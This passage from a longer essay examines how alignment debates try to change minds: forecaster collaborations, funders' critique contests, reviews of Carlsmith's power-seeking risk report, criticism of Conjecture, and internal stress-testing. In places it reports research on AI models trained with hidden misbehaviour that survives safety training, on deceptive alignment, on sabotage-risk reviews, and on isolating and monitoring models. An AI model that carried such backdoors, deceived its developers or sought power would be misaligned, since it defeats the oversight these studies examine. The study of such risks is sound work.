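The third explanation concerned the more distant future, where the groups were closer than their risk forecasts for 2100 suggest. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Both also saw a substantial chance that AI would eventually do great harm, which the survey defined as extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale.

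| Period in which AI first does great harm | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not within a thousand years | 70% | 60% |

The median concerned participant predicted that AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic predicted 2450. Sceptics gave several reasons for their later date. Some important tasks might need humans long after AI had mastered most others, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software. Societies might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance, and the median concerned participant 4%.

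The two groups disagree about the danger itself as well as its timing. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.02%. The totals look similar partly because they include much milder outcomes, and nobody has a record of accurate forecasts a thousand years ahead. A commenter on the institute's summary pointed out that AI might "displace" humans in harmless ways, for instance if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests.

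The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments often fail. Concerned participants started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

A concerned participant with the alias Teshi observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, whereas concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has four items and each item has a 50% chance. The first method gives a 6% chance of extinction and the second gives 94%. Both calculations are correct, but the two groups disagree about which outcome will happen by default, and more careful arithmetic would not resolve that disagreement.

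This explanation fits what participants wrote, but it has the weakest support of the four. Rosenberg and colleagues inferred participants' worldviews from the discussions rather than measuring them. They could have tested the explanation by asking the same people about an unrelated topic, such as nuclear war, to see whether the same difference in reasoning appeared.

### Who took part and what they had at stake

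With 11 people on each side, one or two unusual members can change a ranking, and the researchers acknowledge that many of their questions are not reliably better than others. They published their data and code in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so others can recalculate the scores, but getting more data would require new participants.

The choice of sceptics matters more for alignment research. Nine of the 11 were generalists, and several admitted that technical questions were beyond their expertise. They could dispute the claim that AI is likely to kill everyone, but they were less able to judge whether checking an AI's work is easier than doing it, or whether a particular training method will fail. An alignment researcher who learned that superforecasters put the risk at 0.1% would learn little from their reasons about which technique to study. A machine-learning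 researcher who accepted the danger but rejected the field's usual methods might have been more useful, but the study had no group of such people.

No participant's research was at stake either, whereas Kahneman's collaborators had published theories that a bad result could damage. The 2023 participants used aliases, worked for an hourly rate and defended a probability for the year 2100. The organisers did not ask them what researchers should do differently if one side was right. Some sceptics thought researchers might not need to do anything differently. One said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and called for the same policy.

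The study still had one useful negative result. Its 22 participants had enough time, a moderator and good arguments on both sides, but the two camps ended with median forecasts of 0.12% and 20%. Before 2023, people could reasonably hope that these conditions would make the camps converge. Anyone who organises another exchange of general arguments about AI extinction should expect it to record the disagreement and improve understanding, but not count on it to change the forecasts.

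### A joint statement in 2025

Two years later, people with more at stake in public made a similar search. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread gradually, like electricity. Both came out in April 2025, and each side later criticised the other. From the *AI 2027* side, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that AI progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground was hard to find and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

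In July 2025 Larsen and Kapoor attended a workshop with Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions they strongly disagreed on and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a list of points both sides agreed on, and all the authors revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

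Much of the agreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. All five authors think AI will be a normal technology until then, but that it would no longer be one if strong AGI arrived within ten years. They expected strong AGI no earlier than 2029. They also thought that AI might beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 and yet, in 2029, still sometimes fail to book a flight.

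Some of this agreement is about a hypothetical. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory by making language models larger. They believe it would take long experience in the real world, which would slow development. When they accept that the arrival of strong AGI within ten years would be abnormal, they are describing a result that would count against their framework. That is useful, but it doesn't bring the two forecasts any closer.

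The most important remaining disagreement for alignment researchers is about control. Both sides consider alignment unsolved, want more research on it and think people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Narayanan and Kapoor expect other safeguards, such as limits on what AI systems may do, to provide much of the protection. The *AI 2027* team agrees for weaker systems but expects those safeguards to fail as AI becomes superhuman. The statement includes no test that could settle this disagreement, which would matter more than the date of strong AGI to a funder choosing between work on alignment and work on control.

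The statement is stronger evidence of understanding than the 2023 survey, because each author approved the description of his own position. It is weak evidence of changed beliefs. The *AI 2027* team did move their median dates for strong AGI, from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April to 2030, 2035 and 2033 in November, but they attributed this to events and to improvements in their forecasting model.

The workshop also ran into a problem seen in the 2021 conversations and with Blake and Yael. When two views make the same predictions for the next few years, events in those years can't show which is right, and a surprise may count against both, as the Olympiad result did against both experts and superforecasters. The authors said they were working together on measurements that would distinguish between their two predicted futures before either arrived.

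AI may help with such searches. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used it in a psychology dispute about how much members of minority groups stand out (*AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). The organisers of the 2023 study had about 250 ideas for cruxes and collected forecasts on only a few dozen, so a system that could screen thousands might find a better one. But Kapoor and Kokotajlo would still have to wait for the answer, whereas psychologists who agree on a decisive question can run the experiment.

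## Prizes for critiques

A funder can offer prizes for the best essays arguing against its views, whereas the organisers of an adversarial collaboration have to find opponents and persuade them to give up weeks of their time. If the funder's own staff judge the essays, a persuasive one could quickly affect what the funder pays for, because the judges also help to choose the grants. But these judges are scoring criticism of their own judgement, and they can award every prize without changing their minds.

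Organisations linked to effective altruism opened three large contests of this kind in 2022 and 2023. Two were entirely about AI.

### The Future Fund's offer

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that improved its assumptions about AI. The fund suspected it was making at least one of three mistakes: focusing on AI when it was "a misguided sideshow", giving AI too little attention, or concentrating on the wrong part of the problem. The answer would affect how it spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

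The fund published its probabilities and offered prize money for arguments that changed them. It defined AGI, roughly, as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and goes extinct or loses most of its potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
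| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

These thresholds made it somewhat easier to win by arguing that the risk was lower. Moving from 15% to 7% divides the odds by 2.3, while moving from 15% to 35% multiplies them by 3. For the $1.5 million prizes the factors are 5.7 and 17, so an entrant who thought the fund underestimated the risk needed much stronger evidence.

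The fund also promised at least six smaller prizes, though it might award fewer if anyone won a larger one. It acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters would therefore independently review some popular entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant could still receive $200,000.

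The fund asked readers to predict why the competition might fail, and they suggested many reasons. The probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund, and one reader thought it odd to pay so much to change one person's mind. Another wanted to argue that the risk was higher but did not know which of Beckstead's beliefs to attack, since Beckstead had presumably read the same arguments. A third thought three months was long enough for people who already had a counterargument, but too short to discover a new one.

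Readers also disagreed about the thresholds. One proposed paying a fixed amount per bit of information, so that an essay that shifted the fund's view partway to a threshold would still earn something. Another replied that a shift a tenth as large is worth only about a hundredth as much to a funder, because it changes a tenth as many decisions and improves each by a tenth as much. On that reasoning, it makes sense to pay mainly for large shifts. The fund reserved the right to split a prize between entries that together crossed a threshold.

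A harder problem to fix was that the largest prizes covered only part of what the fund wanted to know. Convincing Beckstead that the danger was real but his grants could do nothing about it, or that most alignment agendas share a false assumption, would have changed his spending without changing any number in the table. The fund had named working on the wrong part of the problem as one of its three possible mistakes, but none of the largest prizes was for showing that it had made this one.

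The competition never tested whether offering $1.5 million could change minds. On 10 November, six weeks before the deadline, the fund's whole team resigned in an open letter. Fortune (2022) quoted their regret that the fund would probably be unable to honour "many committed grants". FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably not be paid.

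### Open Philanthropy's contest

Eleven days after the resignations, Jason Schukraft (2022) of Open Philanthropy promised a replacement contest in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Essays written for the Future Fund's contest would be eligible. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) set out the terms the following March in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. The prizes totaled $225,000, with two each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. The largest was a thirtieth of the Future Fund's top prize.

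Each essay had to address either how likely AGI is to arrive by 1 January 2043 or, if it arrives by 2070, how likely an existential catastrophe is because humans lose control of it.

The judges were Open Philanthropy employees, and they stayed anonymous so that entrants could not tailor essays to one person's beliefs. Their estimates ran from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. On the first question, colleagues at one funder therefore already spanned the full range between the Future Fund's lower and upper thresholds for a $500,000 prize. An essay arguing for 10% on that question would have seemed heterodox to one judge and ordinary to another.

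Judges gave two-thirds of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and one-third for clarifying the concepts involved. A change in belief could leave a judge's central estimate the same, for instance if the judge only became less certain about the date of AGI. An essay could also earn credit by identifying a crux. It could therefore win without making any judge think AGI or catastrophe more or less likely.

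The 2023 contest treated unknown entrants better than the Future Fund's plan would have. The Future Fund had not planned to read every entry and would have relied partly on recommendations from people it trusted. One reader had objected that half the winners of another recent Open Philanthropy prize had received almost no votes or comments on the forum. In the 2023 contest, the judges received every good-faith entry and chose at least 24 finalists, then six winners.

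The contest drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023) named the winners on 29 September in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, which also reported a separate $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute for its 2022 tournament. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023), a grant record from Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of Open Philanthropy's spending, lists the full $225,000 for the six winning essays.

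Schukraft said the winning essays were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges were. One second prize went to David Wheaton, who argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals, is less than 1% likely by default. The other went to Zach Freitas-Groff, who used classes of comparable events to estimate the chance of an AI takeover. The two third prizes went to Michael Cohen, who argued that AI trained to imitate people is probably not an existential danger, and Alex Bates, who wrote about uncertainty in AI forecasts.

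Many people had argued the other way. The forum page *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists 19 publicly posted entries, including "P(doom|AGI) is high" and "Without a trajectory change, the development of AGI is likely to go badly". Neither of these won. An essay that put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1% didn't win either, so extreme scepticism was not enough to win.

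### What interest rates say about AI

One first prize went to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish for *AGI and the EMH* (2023), which argued that prices in financial markets did not reflect an expectation of transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years. The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors collectively know.

The argument starts with people's reasons for saving. If they expect AI to make them vastly richer, they have less reason to save today, and if they expect it to kill them they have less reason still. Either way they lend less, so borrowers have to offer more, and interest rates rise. In the standard equation,

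r = ρ + σg,

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the chance that they will be dead), g is economic growth, and σ measures how much people want to keep their spending steady over time. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, a common definition of "explosive" growth, gives 31%. At the end of 2022 the actual US rate on 30-year loans was 1.6%.

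Chow and colleagues concluded that either AI was further away than many researchers thought or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money on AI safety.

The 31% figure applies only if everyone is certain of explosive growth. The essay also considers uncertainty, and finds that Cotra's forecasts would still imply much higher rates than the market's. But a modest chance of AGI would raise rates only modestly. Suppose AI has a probability π of making savings worthless before a bond matures in T years, by killing the owners or making them too rich to need the money. The bond should lose about that fraction of its price, which raises its annual yield by roughly −ln(1 − π)/T. A 50% chance within ten years adds 6.9 percentage points. A 20% chance within 20 years, close to the Future Fund's forecast, adds only 1.1. The US 30-year rate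 moved by more than that during 2022. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors did not confidently expect AGI within a decade, but it is hard to tell from them whether investors believed the Future Fund's 20% or a sceptic's 5%.

The best reply is that well-informed investors wouldn't push interest rates up. Someone who foresees transformative AI gains nothing by betting on higher rates, because the winnings would arrive when she is dead or no longer needs them. She might spend more now, but tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. On this view, interest rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed ones.

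A commenter on that reply pointed out that investors can profit before AGI arrives, as other people come to share their view, and that some had already done so by buying shares in companies such as Nvidia. He agreed that interest rates were a poor indicator, but thought share prices and conversations with investors showed directly that most of them did not expect AGI soon. So the essay was probably right about what investors believed, but it gave less reason to defer to them than it first seemed to.

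### Evolution and the sharp left turn

The other first prize went to Quintin Pope for an essay on the "sharp left turn", a predicted stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, because brains evolved slowly and then produced civilisation in a tiny fraction of the time.

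In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that the jump in human capabilities had a cause that AI training lacks. Each generation of animals takes many billions of learning steps, but almost everything it learns disappears when it dies, and the species' genes change only slightly. Once humans could pass much of their knowledge to their children, it accumulated instead of being lost. AI developers already keep what their models learn, so they have no comparable loss to eliminate. Pope still thinks AI could speed up its own development by contributing to AI research, but he expects a less abrupt change, with more opportunity to experiment along the way.

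Christiano had made a related point about evolution to Yudkowsky in 2021, so the judges were rewarding a fuller version of an objection that some alignment researchers already accepted.

The most damaging reply disputes Pope's historical account. Other animals also pass on what they learn, through teaching and imitation. In parts of the monkey cortex, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it, which suggests that they support imitation. If animals could pass on learning long before civilisation, something else may have made civilisation possible. One candidate is the start of cultural evolution, in which ideas compete and improve much faster than genes. If humans stumbled on that by luck, AI systems might stumble on something similar.

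A reader answered that imitation conveys far less than speech, since it shows how to do something but not why it works. That is a fair defence of the importance of language. But Pope's conclusion requires knowing why humans took off, and knowing it well enough to be sure that AI can't do the same for a similar reason. The evidence doesn't seem strong enough for that.

Another critic objected to the words "no evidence". If human abilities had grown steadily over millions of years, and people still mainly pursued the survival of their genes, AI researchers would have found this reassuring, so our actual history must be at least slightly worrying. If Pope is right about the mechanism, though, it may be only very slightly worrying.

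### What the judges said afterwards

When Schukraft announced the winners, he warned that the judges did not endorse all of the winning entries' arguments. Sometimes they liked an entry because it argued "crisply" for a conclusion they rejected, since a clear argument is easier for others to engage with. He could also imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners.

A reader then asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views. Schukraft replied that staff opinions varied, and that even among the judges he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton". He wasn't surprised that the winners were sceptics, because the judges were looking for the best challenges to their worldview.

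His answer allows for small changes, or for larger ones in a few individuals. It is compatible with the scoring rules, because the best of 135 essays wins even if it moves a judge by only one percentage point. But it gives outsiders little to learn from. Another reader asked which submissions had changed which judges' minds, and a third feared that most of the work would be wasted because nobody knew which arguments the judges had found useful. The organisers had collected the judges' estimates before the contest. If they had collected them again in September and published both sets, they would have had the before-and-after evidence that the third level of effect requires.

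The announcement mentions no grant that changed because of an essay, but it came only four months after the deadline, which is early to expect one. Open Philanthropy went on making large AI grants, so it clearly did not decide that AI was a minor concern. That continued spending does not show whether the essays affected which projects it chose. Any scepticism the essays caused would probably have had less effect on the overall AI budget than AI progress since 2023.

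### Where a critique led to a correction

The Centre for Effective Altruism ran a broader criticism and red-teaming contest in 2022, with a deadline of 1 September. It received 341 submissions and divided $120,000 among 31 winners. Two of the ten largest awards were for essays about AI.

Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for reviewing "biological anchors", Cotra's method of forecasting AGI. One anchor is the total computation that evolution needed to produce intelligence, which serves as an upper bound on what AI developers would need. Lin objected that developers would first have to choose which kinds of algorithm to search, and that nobody knows how to specify a set that contains a workable design and can be searched efficiently. She also gave reasons why the AI designs of 2022 might not scale to AGI. The judges admired the review but complained that it did not help people decide what to believe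 instead.

Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for an essay on Leo Szilard and Daniel Ellsberg, well-meaning people who helped drive an arms race. He feared AI researchers would convince themselves they were in a race too. The judges found his recommendations vague.

One judge later wrote that Lin's review had left them less convinced by the evolutionary anchor. The judge named both the belief that changed and the argument they credited, which is more than Schukraft offered. But this is one person's recollection, and the judge did not quantify the change.

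An essay on an unrelated subject had a clearer effect, although it won only $1,000. Its three authors re-examined the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of treating children for intestinal worms, and argued that it didn't account for the benefits fading over time. GiveWell agreed that accounting for this would lower its estimate. It said that if it had made the correction earlier, it would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants, and that the essay would probably change some of its future recommendations.

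GiveWell ranks charities with a published model, so critics can calculate how a mistake in one input changes where money goes. The AI contests asked about the probability of unprecedented events, and no formula connects a funder's estimates of those probabilities to its choice between two alignment projects. A funder that wants a contest to affect its grants could publish its reasoning for particular grants and ask critics to challenge it.

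Slow effects are also hard to detect. One judge, who read 170 of the 341 submissions, thought that fundamental criticism rarely changes anyone's mind on first reading. In the judge's view, it shifts a few assumptions, and about three years later the reader holds a different view and has forgotten where it came from. If this is right, polling judges only when they announce the winners would miss some of the effect. However, anyone defending a contest with no visible results would also have a reason to favor this theory.

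### Who enters and who judges

The average entrant could expect about $1,700 from Open Philanthropy's contest and about $350 from the Centre for Effective Altruism's. This is a poor offer for a specialist who would need weeks to learn a funder's assumptions and who doubts that its staff will be persuaded. The prizes suit people who already follow the debate and have an argument ready. The judge who read 170 submissions in 2022 found dozens of new points, but also many repeats, some dating from 2011. Most academic papers criticised a version of effective altruism that was years out of date. Another judge noticed that the movement's loudest online critics had not entered, perhaps because they wanted to end the movement rather than improve it.

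In 2023, Schukraft expected the same problem. He told the philosopher David Thorstad that most entries would probably come from people who shared Open Philanthropy's basic worldview. He also worried that the judges might "fail to recognize an excellent point" in an entry from a radically different worldview because they were unfamiliar with its style and standards of argument.

Thorstad wanted outside judges for this reason. He said a foundation offering a scientific prize would normally put only one or two of its own people on the panel and would allow at least six months for original research. Schukraft had considered outsiders but decided against them because the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, which an outsider would find harder to represent. Several readers agreed, since an argument that impresses an outside judge but not the funder won't affect any grants.

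Only a funder's staff can say what changed their minds, but they are badly placed to notice a good argument that they failed to understand. The Future Fund's plan for a second jury would have addressed this by letting outsiders reward entries the staff had passed over. Machine-learning researchers who doubt the field's usual assumptions might serve better on such a jury than superforecasters, who underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament. The staff could then reread each essay that they had rejected but the jury had picked, and publish a reply to it.

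## Commissioned and outside criticism of research agendas

In a prize contest, critics choose what to attack, and the funder decides afterwards which critics deserve attention. Criticism can also be aimed at a particular piece of work. A funder or author can invite reviewers, outsiders can publish unsolicited criticism, or a company can keep a team that regularly looks for faults in its safety arguments. These arrangements differ in how much the critic can see, how free the critic is to disagree, and whether anyone has to wait for the critic's answer.

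### Invited reviewers and a 5% estimate

In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a draft report on whether power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He split the argument into six premises, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities to get about 5%. Open Philanthropy asked for written reviews and published twelve. An economist wrote another but did not want it published in that format.

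The reviewers included Soares, Kokotajlo and Nanda, who already worked on AI risk, as well as four academic philosophers, a computer scientist and a software engineer. Reviewers sent their answers to Open Philanthropy, which planned to pass them to Carlsmith but would take private comments separately, according to the instructions on Leopold Aschenbrenner's completed form, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021). According to Ben Garfinkel's copy of the form, reviewers could also question Carlsmith by email or on a call. Because the report relied on reasoning and not on secret data, this was about as much access as a critic could want. But the reviewers had no power to hold the report back, and Aschenbrenner dated his review August 2021, four months after the draft became public.

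Their estimates of the overall risk ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Seven reviewers estimated less than Carlsmith's 5%, and five estimated more. In 2023 Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters about the same premises, again with funding from Open Philanthropy.

| Premise, given the ones above it | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Kokotajlo | Superforecasters |
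|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI that plans and acts is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 75% | 77% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 0.1% | 75% | 58% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 30% | 90% | 25% |
| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 40% | 0.5% | 95% | 5% |
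| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% | 65% | 1% |

The format makes it easy to find where two people disagree. Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree mostly about whether alignment is hard and whether misaligned AI could disempower everyone. Their differences on those two premises make Thorstad's estimate 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's, and the other four premises together lower it by only another factor of about seven. Thorstad was slightly more confident than Carlsmith that powerful AI would arrive in time, so people pursuing this disagreement could skip AI timelines.

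The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, so they expected powerful AI to arrive and to be difficult to align. But they were more optimistic about what would happen next, giving misaligned AI only a 5% chance of going on to disempower humanity.

Several reviewers objected to the format, much as Teshi later did in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Soares and Kokotajlo called the problem a "multi-stage fallacy", and Lifland wanted the report to ask what had to go right. The estimates lend this objection some support. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%, although the product of a group's combined forecasts need not match its overall forecast. People seem to have had in mind routes to catastrophe that the six premises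 left out.

The format didn't guarantee understanding either. Open Philanthropy's summary of the reviews flags one anonymous reviewer's answer as a possible misreading of the premise.

### The exchange between Soares and Carlsmith

Carlsmith replied to some reviewers, and Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) includes his replies to Soares. Soares used a shorter version of the argument with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%. He also said he would use his own notion of dangerous AI rather than Carlsmith's definition. Part of the gap between Soares's 77% and Carlsmith's 5% may therefore exist because they were answering different questions.

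Like Yudkowsky in his argument with Christiano, Soares thought that 90% of a technology would not have 90% of its effect, and gave the example of a nanomachine. Carlsmith doubted this, since early aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet and then got steadily better. Soares then said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds. Carlsmith found this example "more convincing" and agreed that one step up in model size might bring a similar gap in quality.

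They also found a question whose answer would matter to Soares. Carlsmith suggested that an AI might do useful engineering through rigid routines, as a squirrel stores nuts without any general ability to plan for winter. Soares agreed that if anyone could design world-saving technology this way, doing so should become the immediate top priority, but he didn't expect it to be feasible. Yudkowsky gave Ngo nearly the same answer about theorem-proving in 2021, so the review mostly repeated a known disagreement, though it added Soares's and Carlsmith's probabilities.

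Carlsmith acknowledged some probability that it is misguided to think of AI systems as roughly rational agents pursuing goals, and he suspected that this picture had slipped into his report in places. Soares shared the assumption, so he was unlikely to press him on it. Reviewers further from their views raised the point instead. Garfinkel was wary of the report's reliance on "objectives", and the philosopher David Wallace suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals to build such a system at all.

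### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, which went against the majority of his reviewers. Most of the practices in alignment have failed to produce a change of belief that can be measured in this way.

In a later essay, Carlsmith wrote that he realised fairly soon after releasing the report that 5% was too low. He had given a 65% chance to powerful AI systems being built by 2070, so his overall estimate of 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they were built. When he imagined facing a machine that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be "more than 8% scared".

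Carlsmith's explanation mentions no reviewer. Soares's review could have helped, since his premises imply a 90% risk if such systems are built, and Carlsmith decided that his own estimate of that conditional risk was too low. But Carlsmith describes checking his own numbers against each other, and anyone who could do the arithmetic could have prompted him to do that.

Carlsmith's reason is also open to challenge. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Carlsmith raises this objection himself and answers that his future self will have seen far more evidence about AI, so he trusts that self's fear more than he would a phobia. That seems reasonable for evidence he has good grounds to expect, but imagined fear is a weak guide to whether the right estimate is 10% or 30%.

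The superforecasters moved him less. He said he had shifted only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions this distant. He had also already allowed for many thoughtful people thinking the risk was lower than he did, so another dissenter could change his mind only with a new argument.

Thorstad, the most sceptical reviewer, also changed his view, but he moved further from the author's. He later called his own one-in-five-million estimate "too generous" and doubted that estimating AI risk made methodological sense at all.

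### Uninvited critics of alignment laboratories

Open Philanthropy wrote the questions that its reviewers answered. In 2023, a group of anonymous authors chose their own questions for a series of posts about prominent alignment organisations. They began with Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory in California, and wrote about Conjecture in June. They sent Conjecture a draft beforehand and published its full reply.

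The critics wrote that Conjecture had raised about $10 million in 2022 and had grown to at least 22 people in little more than a year. They judged that all its public research combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is easier to publish than a full conference paper, and that its researchers often didn't state in their posts how confident they were or what evidence they had. They advised Conjecture to stop hiring junior staff until it had a promising research direction and to review its work internally before publishing. They also advised job-seekers to go elsewhere and funders to wait.

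The detailed criticism of Conjecture's research was largely about work it had already left behind. In November 2022 Conjecture had moved to a new agenda called cognitive emulation, which aimed to build AI that reaches its answers through human-like steps. It was withholding details because it thought some of them might be dangerous to publish, so the critics could see little of the new work. The critics also alleged that Conjecture had described itself one way to investors and another way to the safety community. Because their sources had asked for confidentiality, they gave no specific incident that Conjecture could answer or readers could check.

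Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and declined to respond line by line. It said most of the content came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022. The critics answered that over 90% of the post was based on public information and their own impressions. Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak, but it had said so publicly before the critique appeared.

The documented changes were to the critique. The critics softened its tone, especially about Conjecture's chief executive, removed a reference to a private conversation and some figures on planned growth, and added detail about for whom working there might still be a good idea. In its reply, Conjecture announced no change of plan and offered a public debate, which the critics declined for lack of time.

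One reader did change his mind in the comments. He had thought it irresponsible to advise people publicly against joining Conjecture on this much evidence. Another reader pointed out that people often recommend employers on almost no evidence, and asked why a warning should have to meet a higher standard. The first reader then moved from thinking the advice "unjustified" to thinking the critics "should have used different wording", and called this a substantial change. This is a clear case of the third level of effect, although the belief that changed was about how to criticise a laboratory, not how to align an AI.

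The same reader raised a harder problem. Conjecture was trying many risky ideas in the hope that one would succeed, and such a laboratory will look unproductive until one does. If critics punish it for early failures, researchers will switch to small, safe projects. Kitcher's chemists face the same pressure when some of them need to keep working on the less promising method. The critics replied that $10 million and twenty people were a lot to commit to speculation, and asked how anyone should judge such a laboratory if not by its results. Neither side said how much time or money the laboratory could use without results before that should count against its approach, and a funder would need such a limit to apply either argument.

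It is also unclear which side held the heterodox view. The critics judged Conjecture by the standards of machine-learning conferences and compared it with better-established alignment groups. Conjecture replied that the critics took the consensus of San Francisco Bay Area researchers for granted, and that the underlying dispute was about strategy, because Conjecture thought companies should be banned from developing superintelligence. The critics denied that this had influenced them. They may well have been right about the quality of the research. But criticism from outside an organisation can come from the field's mainstream, and it then pushes an unusual laboratory towards ordinary practice.

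Other uninvited criticism is less personal. In 2023, AI-Plans, a website that collects alignment proposals, began holding events at which volunteers wrote critiques for judges to rank. A volunteer can do well even if the proposal's author never reads the critique. The critique puts an objection on record, but it goes further only if the author responds.

### Teams paid to find the flaws

A company can give its critics access that no outsider has. Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, which runs experiments to show how the company's alignment methods might fail. Evan Hubinger, who had previously worked at MIRI, introduced it in January 2024. In its first published study, the team deliberately trained models to misbehave in particular circumstances and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. This is evidence against relying on such training once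 a model already misbehaves, though it doesn't show how often models would develop the behaviour without being deliberately trained to.

The members of such a team are assigned to criticise, like Nemeth's devil's advocates, but they may also believe what they say. Her experiments suggest that it matters whether colleagues think the critics are sincere. The team also produces experimental results, which colleagues can check without judging the critics' sincerity.

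In 2025 Anthropic went further and asked METR to review a report which concluded that the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4 was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but criticised parts of the reasoning, and it published its review so readers could see the disagreement. METR still depended on Anthropic for any information that was not public. The review appeared in October, and customers had been using the model since May, so the review could not have delayed the release even if it had found serious problems.

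OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge in AI models in ways that make it hard to write arguments as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power.

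In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company handles a model in three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

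A good reviewer probably matters most when a model moves from research to staff use. During research, OpenAI relies on isolating and monitoring the model because it thinks alignment methods alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. Once staff begin using the model in their work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code. Isolation then offers less protection, so OpenAI has to rely more on the alignment methods it didn't trust on their own during research, together with filters and monitoring. A reviewer should ask whether these protections would fail under the same conditions, as Dung and Mai ask of alignment techniques.

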